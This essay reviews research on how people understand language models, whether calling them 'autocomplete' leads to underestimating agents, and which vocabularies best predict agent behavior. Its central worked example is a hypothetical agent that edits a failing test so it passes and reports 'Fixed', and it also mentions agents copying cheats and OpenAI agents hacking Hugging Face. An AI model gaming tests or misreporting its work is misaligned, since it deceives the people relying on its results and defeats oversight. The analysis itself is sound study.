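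Enock and Margetts collected both answers but do not report a comparison between the regular users who found chatbots human-like and those who did not. Most of this research has the same gap.

| Source | Belief measured | Attitude measured | Do they report how the two are related? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How do people think AI works?* | How a chatbot produces answers | Attitudes to AI, in the original poll | No |
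| Anthis and colleagues | Mental capacities and sentience | Expected harm and extinction | Not in the main results |
| Enock and Margetts | How human-like chatbots feel | Worry about risks | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | Metaphors for AI | Trust and willingness to use AI | Yes, but they did not measure fear |
| Colombatto and colleagues | Intelligence, feelings and consciousness | Trust and taking advice | Yes, but they did not measure fear |

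Evidence on AI literacy does not settle whether people's understanding of language models predicts their fears. The American poll amounts to a short literacy test, but the analysis breaks down the results by education, age and use, not by concern about AI. In the training role-play, greater literacy did not clearly reduce trust. The practitioners in Loakman and Lin's study were less negative about AI than the public, although they attributed more of a mind to it.

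Many polls also ask about "AI" without saying which kind. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. But according to Pew's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), only 29 percent think first of chatbots when they hear "AI", and another 6 percent think of generative AI or language models. Eight percent think of robots and science fiction, including "The Terminator". So a person can believe that ChatGPT is a glorified search engine and still be afraid of AI, because they fear a different kind of AI.

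### Harmless or merely unreliable?

People who say that a language model doesn't understand anything may conclude that it is harmless, or that nobody should rely on its answers. If the first conclusion is common, people who see less understanding in a model should fear it less. If the second is common, they should be less willing to take its advice and might worry more about false information.

Colombatto and colleagues' data fit the conclusion about reliability. Participants judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw an answer attributed to ChatGPT, and could then change their own. The attributed answers came from earlier participants, and only 62 percent were correct. When that answer contradicted their own, participants switched 58 percent of the time. Those who rated ChatGPT higher on intelligence, a set of ten capacities such as reasoning, memory and knowing,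 switched more often.

People who attributed more feelings to ChatGPT were slightly less willing to switch to its answers. There was strong evidence that people who attributed more consciousness to it did not take more of its advice, although they said they trusted it more in general. Telling users that a chatbot reasons badly might make them more careful with its answers, but only an experiment could establish that, because Colombatto and colleagues measured people's beliefs without trying to change them. People may also think ChatGPT is intelligent because they trust its answers.

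The link Cheng and colleagues found between competence and trust suggests the same conclusion. Neither study tests whether people who see less intelligence in a model are also less afraid of it. The British question about worry can't distinguish between the two conclusions, because "potential risks" covers wrong medical advice as well as loss of control.

The smaller AIMS survey from 2023 may be the best existing data for testing whether people who doubt that language models can reason conclude that they are unreliable or that they are harmless. Its 1,099 participants rated language models' ability to reason, seek power and decide their own goals. They also said how much they trusted AI, whether it was likely to cause human extinction (47.9 percent agreed) and whether humanity would be able to control powerful AI systems (57.2 percent agreed). If low ratings for reasoning went with low trust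 but not with less fear of extinction, that would suggest people conclude "unreliable" rather than "harmless". A sample that size could reliably detect correlations as small as about 0.08. Anthis and colleagues have made the data public, so anyone could check this without running a new survey.

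## Have deflationary descriptions led people to underestimate AI agents?

Some people who call language models autocomplete have badly underestimated them, but nobody has shown that the description caused the mistake. People can underestimate an agent in three ways. They may think it cannot do a task that it can do. They may fail to foresee what it will do unasked, such as working around a restriction. Or they may misjudge how much its abilities and behavior matter for jobs, politics or safety. Mistakes about ability are the easiest to check, because skeptics have made many forecasts about what language models would never do.

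### Forecasts about ability

In a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun made a well-known prediction that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that when someone pushes a table, an object lying on it moves too. He believed that no text in the world explains this. The text-only model behind the first ChatGPT, released later that year, could already answer the question. (Newer models are a poorer test, because many also learn from images and may have read about LeCun's example.) A model can learn a fact that no text states. People constantly write about cups on trays and boxes on carts, and a model predicts such sentences better if it treats an object as moving with whatever supports it.

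LeCun forecast failure because he thought text contains too little information about the physical world, not on the grounds that language models are "just statistics". When Fridman put that criticism to him in the same interview, LeCun called such discussions "kind of pointless" and said that intelligence itself might be statistics of a particular kind.

In *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters*, the computer scientist Cal Newport observed that information passes through a model like GPT-4 in one direction, without loops, and concluded that no amount of size or training would let it truly plan. This is a fair description of a single pass. But a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps and reads them back, and an agent also reads the results of its commands, so the whole system can try something and change course. OpenAI reported in "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026)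 that its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Newport could answer that this is not *true* planning, but then his claim can no longer be used to predict which tasks an agent will fail. He also wrote that the supposed limit did not necessarily make people safe from building a real HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

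In fall 2025 the magazine n+1 predicted that AI's pace of improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall". The publication Transformer points out that three much stronger models came out within weeks. The forecast was understandable, since GPT-5 had disappointed many people. *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*, a reply to an editorial by Gary Marcus, conceded that OpenAI had botched the launch and that GPT-5 was only an incremental improvement on the company's other recent models. But GPT-5 was still a very large improvement on the original GPT-4, and in line with the existing trend.

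Progress continued afterwards. When the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. According to QbitAI's "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!", GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version in September 2026. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, also combines many tests into a general index. "The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026" reported a record score on that index, above its earlier trend.

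Marcus has had more success with a different kind of forecast, about a model's reliability rather than the limits of what it can do. *GPT-4*, an index of passages from Astral Codex Ten, includes a bet he offered Scott Alexander before GPT-4 was released. Marcus said that within a day of getting access, he and a colleague would find "lots of examples" of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. GPT-4 did make such mistakes, but the forecast was fairly safe, because a model that gets most problems right can still produce lots of failures in a day.

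Enthusiasts made bad forecasts too. *2025 in AI predictions* grades several of them:

- Elon Musk said AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" in 2025. The verdict is "mostly false", with the caveat that AI's uneven abilities make this hard to judge.
- Victor Taelin, a programmer, was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have artificial general intelligence by the end of 2025. He defined this as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. It didn't happen.
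- Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did.

McLau's miss is the mildest, since forecasts made with 60 percent confidence should be wrong four times in ten. The examples show that skeptics were easiest to prove wrong when they said something would never happen, and enthusiasts when they predicted a specific year. They can't show which side forecasts worse, because people remember and repeat the most striking failures.

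### What people expect AI to do

There is much less evidence on whether people foresee how an agent will behave. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 Americans in August 2025 about a fictional chatbot called Waso. They wrote 24 scenarios based on real incidents, illustrating 12 types of failure, and gave each participant one. About half the participants read only the opening and then described something that could go wrong. The rest also read what did go wrong. One scenario opened with the participant asking Waso for recipes to cook for a friend with a nut allergy, and ended with a recipe containing a cereal with nuts.

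Poor or unsatisfactory output accounted for 28 percent of the failures that participants came up with themselves, and made-up information accounted for 27 percent. They rarely mentioned malicious use or how companies collect data, although the researchers had designed scenarios around both. Li and colleagues conclude that people notice the failures they encounter as users but miss those that begin earlier, when companies design and release a system.

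People's sense of what was likely followed a different pattern. Everyone who read about students handing in essays written by Waso thought this was very likely to happen in real life. Participants generally thought physical injury was less likely than other harms, perhaps because they would be more careful when injury was possible. One said they would not ask AI for a recipe for an allergic friend because "It could be life and death."

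The survey probably understates what people know. Participants had to describe only one thing that could go wrong, so someone who wrote about false information may also have known about scams. Most scenarios cast the participant as the user, which Li and colleagues think discouraged people from imagining misuse. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) suggests that a direct question can bring out much more. Seven of the people interviewed, a third of the sample, mentioned no bad behavior by the AI itself until the interviewer asked about it. When asked, all but two participants in the whole sample gave an example. However, 93 percent of Li's participants already used generative AI, so people with less experience might know less.

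Waso only produces text and pictures, which is a more serious limitation for the question of agents. None of the 12 types of failure involves a system deleting a file, spending money or getting around a block. A participant who knew about all 12 could still be astonished by what Claude did on government websites.

### Guessing an AI's choices

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) compared people's predictions with a model's actual choices, which is closer to the right test. In January 2025, 300 Americans made nine decisions about tokens worth real money. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose, on average, when acting for a busy user. They earned a small bonus for each prediction within 10 percent of the average choice of GPT-4o, a leading model at the time.

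The table shows the averages for five of the problems. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does.

| Problem | People's own choice | Their prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |
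| Tokens bet out of 200, with a 50% chance of getting 2.5 times the bet | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of everyone's average guess (0 to 100) | 51 | 49 | 24 |

Participants expected the AI to choose much as people do. In the prisoner's dilemma, their prediction was 6 points away from human behavior and 41 points away from GPT-4o's, or 13 percent of the way from human behavior to GPT-4o's. Across the nine problems, this share ranged from 8 to 20 percent. They also expected the AI to resemble them personally. Those who bet more tokens themselves predicted that it would bet more. Participants who had used generative AI more did not predict its choices any better.

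He and colleagues call the first pattern "anthropomorphic projection", but a deflationist might well make the same predictions. Someone who thinks a chatbot parrots human writing would naturally guess that it will choose what people choose. They could even expect it to resemble them personally, because people tend to think others are like themselves. When He and colleagues asked a new group to predict other people's choices, that tendency was about as strong as it had been in predictions of the AI's choices. The experiment shows that people expected GPT-4o to be more like humans than it was, but not whether they thought it had a mind or was copying people.

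The results are a problem for Kelsey Piper's advice in The Argument that, for almost any task on a computer, the best way to predict Claude's behavior is to ask what a very smart, very motivated human would do. This may work well for predicting whether Claude can fix a bug, but it works less well when the outcome depends on preferences. GPT-4o gave away nearly half of its user's tokens when asked to share yet almost always refused to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a combination that is hard to imagine from a motivated human assistant.

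The experiment is limited as evidence about agents because GPT-4o had no tools and the prompts made it answer immediately, without reasoning. A closer test would describe an experiment like Vaid's and ask people how many agents will cheat, but nobody seems to have published one. Few people would probably guess how much more common cheating becomes once agents have seen a cheat accepted.

### The cost of expecting a person

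People can hand too many decisions to an AI if they see it as more like themselves than it is. He and colleagues show why with a simple model. Suppose the AI's choice differs from the best choice by *b*, and the user's loss is the square of that difference. A user who perceives only a fraction *r* of the difference expects to lose *r*²*b*² instead of *b*². If *r* is 0.13, as in the prisoner's dilemma, the user would expect less than 2 percent of the true loss.

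In this model, improving the AI can make its users worse off. To use invented numbers, suppose *r* is 0.5, the user can make a default choice with an average loss of 1, and investigating the problem properly would itself mean a loss of more than 1.

| The AI's error | Loss the user expects from delegating | What the user does | Actual average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.10 | Makes the default choice | 1.00 |
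| 1.9 | 0.90 | Delegates | 3.61 |

When the AI became slightly better, the user trusted it far too much. This result is theoretical, since nobody in the experiment delegated anything, but there is some evidence of similar losses in practice. In a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, access to GPT-4 could make management consultants perform worse on tasks that the model handled badly. One of Li's scenarios, about a lawyer who copies a chatbot's research into court filings without checking it, comes from a real incident.

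These harms come from overrating an AI's judgment, which people can do without believing that it feels anything. The harm from seeing feelings in a chatbot is harder to measure, partly because users may see it as a benefit. One of Li's participants praised AI, saying it had "helped me cure my psychological problems", had helped choose nutritional supplements and was sometimes a companion. Li and colleagues saw signs of risky use in the same answer.

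People may also become more likely to overestimate AI as agents improve. Salvaggio warns that when a system seems more reliable, people are more likely to think it suits a task when it doesn't. The same person can both underestimate and overestimate an agent. They may doubt that it can handle a difficult job but let it make routine choices unsupervised, assuming it will choose as they would.

### How much does it matter?

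In June 2025 Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that language models do not and cannot understand anything. Piper complains that Harper has kept promoting the article as a rebuttal to the claim that AI will soon transform employment. This is an unusually clear case of someone judging how much AI will matter from a description of how it works. The inference is poor because an employer can replace a worker with software that understands nothing.

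But the evidence on jobs has not clearly proved Harper's forecast wrong, even if the argument about mechanism was bad. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in a paper whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' "StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline" (November 2026).

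Other judgments about importance are hard to score. The n+1 article, for example, also predicted that the AI bubble would burst, but gave no date. Transformer is concerned about the political effect of such forecasts, because people who expect the technology to collapse by itself have little reason to regulate it or prepare for it. As a sign of what the left may be losing, its article cites a survey in which 44 percent of Republican political consultants used AI for work every day, compared with 28 percent of Democratic ones. Underestimating AI may not explain that gap, since some Democratic consultants may think AI works well but object to it, or expect their clients to object.

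It is also unclear how many people on the left hold the view that Transformer criticizes. Aftermath accused Transformer of inventing ideas to argue against. Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman running for Congress, told Transformer that the people who approach him worry about what AI can do rather than dismiss it.

### Did the phrase cause the mistakes?

Even if people who call language models "autocomplete" underestimate agents more often than others do, the phrase may not be the reason. People who last tried a chatbot in 2023 might be more likely to use the phrase, and also more likely to underestimate agents, than people who use agents every week. The two would then be correlated even if the phrase had no effect on anyone's judgment.

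| | Last tried a chatbot in 2023 | Use agents every week |
|---|---|---|
| Say "it's just autocomplete" | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Underestimate agents, whether or not they say it | 70% | 30% |

Of the 80 people who use the phrase, 48 (60 percent) underestimate agents, compared with 52 (43 percent) of the 120 who don't use it. The 17-point gap comes entirely from past experience with weak models, which makes people more likely both to use the phrase and to underestimate agents.

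Piper's observations fit this explanation. She says most socialists think AI is meaningless hype, except those with data-analysis jobs. Both groups presumably read many of the same magazines and hear the same slogans, so the difference would have to come from their work. This is only her impression, and people who think well of AI may be more willing to take such jobs.

Outdated information could also lead people to underestimate AI agents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz told Transformer that by the time academics publish a paper on AI, it describes models a generation or two behind the best. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a program on AI's future at Cambridge, added that researchers who expect rapid progress have disproportionately gone to work in industry. People who trust universities more than companies would therefore hear mostly from skeptics, whether or not those skeptics used deflationary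 descriptions.

Many people also had reasons to distrust the technology industry's claims about AI. Matt Bruenig, a left-wing writer who doesn't share the autocomplete view, pointed out that the industry had spent the previous decade promoting cryptocurrencies, which he considers useless for production. Ó hÉigeartaigh noted that chief executives are hard to believe when they say their technology might destroy the world and then build it. Self-interest can also distort judgment. Writers whose work AI threatens may prefer to think it is a fad, and investors may prefer to think it will soon do everything. Social pressure can sustain such opinions. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said he was limiting his posts on Bluesky because discussing the subject there was "really fraught".

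Even treating a model too much like a person can lead someone to underestimate it. He and colleagues describe an experiment by Vafa and colleagues in which people saw how an agent had done on one task and guessed how it would do on another. They guessed well when the agent was human but poorly when it was a language model. A person who can't count the letters in a word is unlikely to be good at mathematics, but a language model that can't count them may still be good at it.

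The phrase could still contribute to underestimation by giving people a reason to stop checking what models can do, because a claim about what a model *is* seems to hold however much the model improves. Piper and Transformer both describe readers who treat the phrase this way. But Salvaggio still calls language models parrots while accepting that agents have become much more capable, so people can use the description without underestimating agents. And LeCun made one of the best-known failed forecasts even though he dismissed the debate about "just statistics" as pointless.

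Only an experiment could separate the effect of the phrase from these other causes, and no existing experiment does. The video about next-word prediction made people agree less often with self-contradictory answers, but Chen and colleagues did not ask what viewers thought an agent could do. Researchers could randomly assign people different descriptions of a model, then use He's method of paying them for accurate predictions about agents. They should ask about ability and behavior separately, because the "autocomplete" description might make some predictions more accurate. Someone who thinks a model continues whatever text it receives may be less likely to expect an agent to finish a day's programming, but more likely to guess that it will copy a teammate's cheat.

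## How could models be described more accurately?

A good description of an AI agent should accurately reflect how the agent works and help readers predict what it will do. "Autocomplete" is partly accurate about how an agent works but gives readers little idea of what it will do. Writers have proposed at least four ways to improve on it, and a hypothetical event shows how they differ.

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a program that schedules deliveries. One test fails because the program produced the date February 29, 2026. The agent generates text about the test being too strict, edits the test to accept the date, and finishes with the message "Fixed". All the tests now pass, but the program still schedules deliveries for a day that doesn't exist.

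| Vocabulary | The same event |
|---|---|
| No human terms | A company ran software that generates edits to code and applies them. The success condition was that all tests pass. The software output an edit to a test, then the word "Fixed". |
| Role-play | The model produced text in the role of a programmer, and that character changed the test and announced that the bug was gone. |
| No "reasoning" | The model generated intermediate text about the test being too strict, then an edit to the test. |
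| Goals | The agent was trying to make the tests pass, and changing the test was easier than repairing the program. |

Only the last version gives a reader much idea of what might happen if the company locked the test file. The agent might look for another way to make the tests pass, such as adding a line to the program that handles only this date.

### Taking out the human terms

Inie, Zukerman and Bender made the fullest case for removing human terms in "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'" (*First Monday*, February 2026). They looked at scientific papers, news articles and company blogs. According to Glessmer's *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'"* (2026), they sorted the human-like wording into eight categories, including emotion ("struggles"), communication ("answers") and human roles ("tutor"). They think such wording leads people to trust systems too much, to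 assume that software that writes well can also give health advice, and to lose track of who is to blame when the advice is bad.

The objection to naming parts of programs after human abilities is half a century old. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who in 1976 criticized researchers for calling the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He told them to call it "G0034" instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something.

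In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (June 2026) suggest replacing "answer" with "output", "goal" with "success condition", and "AI agent" with "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator". They admit that some of these replacements are clunky and invite better ideas for the last one.

"Success condition" works well for the delivery program because a writer who uses it has to ask whose condition it was. The company wanted a working program, but the software met a different condition, that the tests pass. "Software manipulator" is a worse replacement because a "manipulator", in everyday English, is a scheming person. "Unverified" is a criticism, and it would become false if somebody verified the system.

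Bender and Inie also want writers to make people the subjects of sentences, so that "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT". Applied mechanically, this rule produces "the programmer used the software to change the test", which puts the blame on someone who asked for a repair and may not have known about the edit. Their other option, a less agentive verb such as "output", avoids misplacing the blame but doesn't identify who was responsible. The sentence should name the developer who rewarded passing tests, the manager who let the agent edit the test file, and whoever accepted the result without looking at it.

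Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) makes a similar case about policy, where human terms can draw attention away from developers and the institutions that use their systems. It recommends more operational language, partly to help with procurement. That seems sensible, because a buyer can check whether software edits test files more easily than whether an assistant is honest. But experiments have found little sign that wording changes how much blame readers place on an AI, so operational language may help more by improving contracts than by changing readers' views.

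Another problem is the advice to say what a system is "good for" instead of what it is "good at". This suits software that does what its users want, but it leaves no obvious place for things a system can do that nobody wanted, such as editing the test.

### What the FrameWorks Institute tested

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (March 2026) recommends that advocates explaining AI to the public start with the simplest definition from its surveys, a computer process for finding patterns in data, and only then add that AI "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". It advises them to explain next that people choose the data, design the system and use the results. It also advises them to say that AI "echoes" and "amplifies" society's biases, and to give concrete examples, such as police software that sends more patrols to Black neighborhoods because past over-policing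 produced more arrests there.

More than 8,200 Americans took part in the research between 2022 and 2024. The FrameWorks Institute interviewed 100 people before and after showing them a text, held six discussion groups of six people each, and ran three survey experiments in which 7,867 participants read either a short message or nothing.

The measured effects were small. Compared with reading nothing, two messages about human involvement lowered agreement that AI doesn't need humans by about 4 percent and 6 percent. The "echo" metaphor alone raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by less than 2 percent, too small a difference to be reliable. A version with the added claim that AI echoes the interests of powerful people raised it by 6.5 percent.

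In the interviews and discussion groups, some participants who had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day "take over" seemed reassured when they read that it has no consciousness. This is the most direct sign in any of the research on descriptions that denying AI a mind can calm fears of losing control. The evidence is still weak, because at most 86 people saw such a text in these sessions, there was no comparison group, and "reassured" is the researchers' impression.

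The FrameWorks Institute counts the reassurance as an advantage because it wants people to think about harms they can do something about now. But the reassurance doesn't follow from the statement, since the delivery agent could get around a lock without being conscious. The definition can therefore leave people with a false expectation even if everything in it is true. The institute's own concern is that people may think a system without human awareness is also free of human error, so it advises against using the denial alone.

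Some of the sample wording also gives an outdated account of how AI systems work. According to one recommended text, humans are eventually "required to interpret AI results and put them to use". In the delivery example, the harness used the result before anyone had interpreted it. The surveys ended in March 2023, when few people had heard of AI agents, and participants didn't have to predict what one would do.

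### Role-play and intermediate text

Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggest treating a chatbot's dialogue as role-play, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. When a model writes "I'm sorry", it is supplying a line for a character, which is not evidence that anyone is sorry. Similarly, if a model writes "Fixed", a reader who thinks of this as a line a programmer might say won't treat it as proof that the program works. Readers who think of the dialogue as role-play would also expect an agent to take more shortcuts if its instructions describe a careless team.

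Role-play is a less suitable description of a model's actions, because a test the model has edited stays edited after the role-play ends. The description also doesn't explain why this character takes shortcuts. If reward training made the shortcut more common, readers need to know that and who chose the reward.

Kambhampati and colleagues make a narrower objection, to calling the text a model generates before its answer "reasoning" or "thoughts". They would call it "intermediate computations". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports their view that the human terms have led even experts to overestimate models. It adds that this text is not necessarily a faithful account of how the model arrived at its answer. So the delivery company shouldn't conclude that the model edited the test *because* it was too strict, or assume that searching the text for signs of cheating will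 catch the next such edit.

"Computations" is also slightly inaccurate. The company can read text that a computation produced, which the model then takes as input. This text can therefore influence the edit without explaining it. "Intermediate text" would be more accurate and less likely to make people think the text isn't worth reading. Neither term helps much with predicting the edit or saying who is responsible for it.

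### When does an agent have a goal?

People argued publicly over goal language in August 2026, after OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate Over AI* (Wright, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote an account in which three "civilizations" of agents rose and fell, and named one agent Philip. Anil Seth, who studies consciousness, called the account "dangerously misleading". According to *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026), critics objected to words such as "felt" and "self-sacrifice". Some thought these words overstated the evidence, some thought they shifted responsibility away from OpenAI, and others thought they prepared the public to grant AI moral standing.

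Atoosa Kasirzadeh asked researchers to stop using loaded words such as "suicide" for the shutdown of an agent. Her colleague Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind and co-author of *Deflating Deflationism*, replied that there are also dangers of "*insufficient* anthropomorphism". He thinks people who see these systems only as tools will imagine them to be more passive and less intelligent than they are. Hurley found that a person's employer did not reliably predict which side they took.

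The argument about blame is weaker than it sounds, because a writer can hold a company responsible and still say plainly what its system did. One critic, Matthew Kenney, did both when he insisted that "OpenAI built a system that hacked HF".

In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke (2026) defends describing agents in human terms because those terms better predict what agents do. During the hack, agents worked on tasks that helped only the group, divided into planners and executors, and let others persuade them to sacrifice themselves. Goedecke says that someone who thinks of AI as broadly human-like would expect all this, while someone who thinks of it as a stochastic parrot needs a new theory for each behavior. He isn't claiming that agents have feelings. He points out that people say Amazon "wants" something without supposing that the company has a mind.

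However, Goedecke's list also includes agents that argued or refused to cooperate. If both self-sacrifice and refusal count as "human-like", the description fits whatever happened but would have been little help in predicting what each agent would do. When people predicted GPT-4o's choices by assuming it would choose as people do, they were often badly wrong.

Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means*, recommends using human terms in a weak sense, to predict what an agent will do, rather than in a strong sense that treats the agent as human in every respect. The strong sense can lead to two opposite mistakes: assuming that the agent won't go to great lengths for a stupid test because no human would, or rejecting the word "wants" because the agent isn't human.

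This seems the best way to use goal language, provided the writer says which goal and what would count against it. Readers may otherwise hear more than the writer means. In an abstract that Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026) reprints, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni argue that words such as "agent" combine a narrow technical meaning with a broader human one. A careful account of the delivery program might therefore borrow from two vocabularies:

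> During training, the developer rewarded the model for passing tests, and the company let it edit the test file. The model changed the test instead of fixing the program. It behaved as if its goal was to make the tests pass, so it may try another way to make them pass if the company locks the file.

The company can check the claim about the agent's goal by locking the file and running the agent again. If the agent then repairs the program or reports that it can't, the writer should withdraw or at least weaken the claim.

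### Which description predicts best?

The entries in the right-hand column of this table are judgments, because nobody seems to have measured whether any of these vocabularies helps readers predict what agents do.

| Description | True of the mechanism? | Would readers expect the edited test? |
|---|---|---|
| No human terms | Yes | Only if the writer spells out the success condition |
| FrameWorks definition | Partly, since it leaves out actions | Probably not |
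| Role-play | Partly, since it leaves out reward training | Only if the setting suggests a careless character |
| "Intermediate computations" | Roughly, but only for the text before the edit | No |
| Goals | It says little about mechanism | Yes, if the writer names the right goal |

To measure it, researchers could ask people who had read different descriptions how likely the delivery agent is to find another shortcut once the company locks the file. They could then run the agent many times and score each forecast with the loss used in next-token training. Suppose the agent takes another shortcut in half of the runs (all the probabilities here are invented):

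| What the reader concluded | Probability given to another shortcut | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| "It only outputs edits" | 20% | 0.92 |
| "It acts as if it aims to pass the tests" | 60% | 0.71 |
| "It is determined to cheat" | 95% | 1.52 |

A lower loss is better. Moderate use of goal language gives the lowest loss here, but the reader who imagines a determined cheat does worse than the one who thinks only of outputs. For an agent that took another shortcut in 5 percent of runs, the reader who thinks only of outputs would do best. An experiment should therefore include several agents, some of which rarely take shortcuts, so that a description can't get the best score just by making people suspicious.
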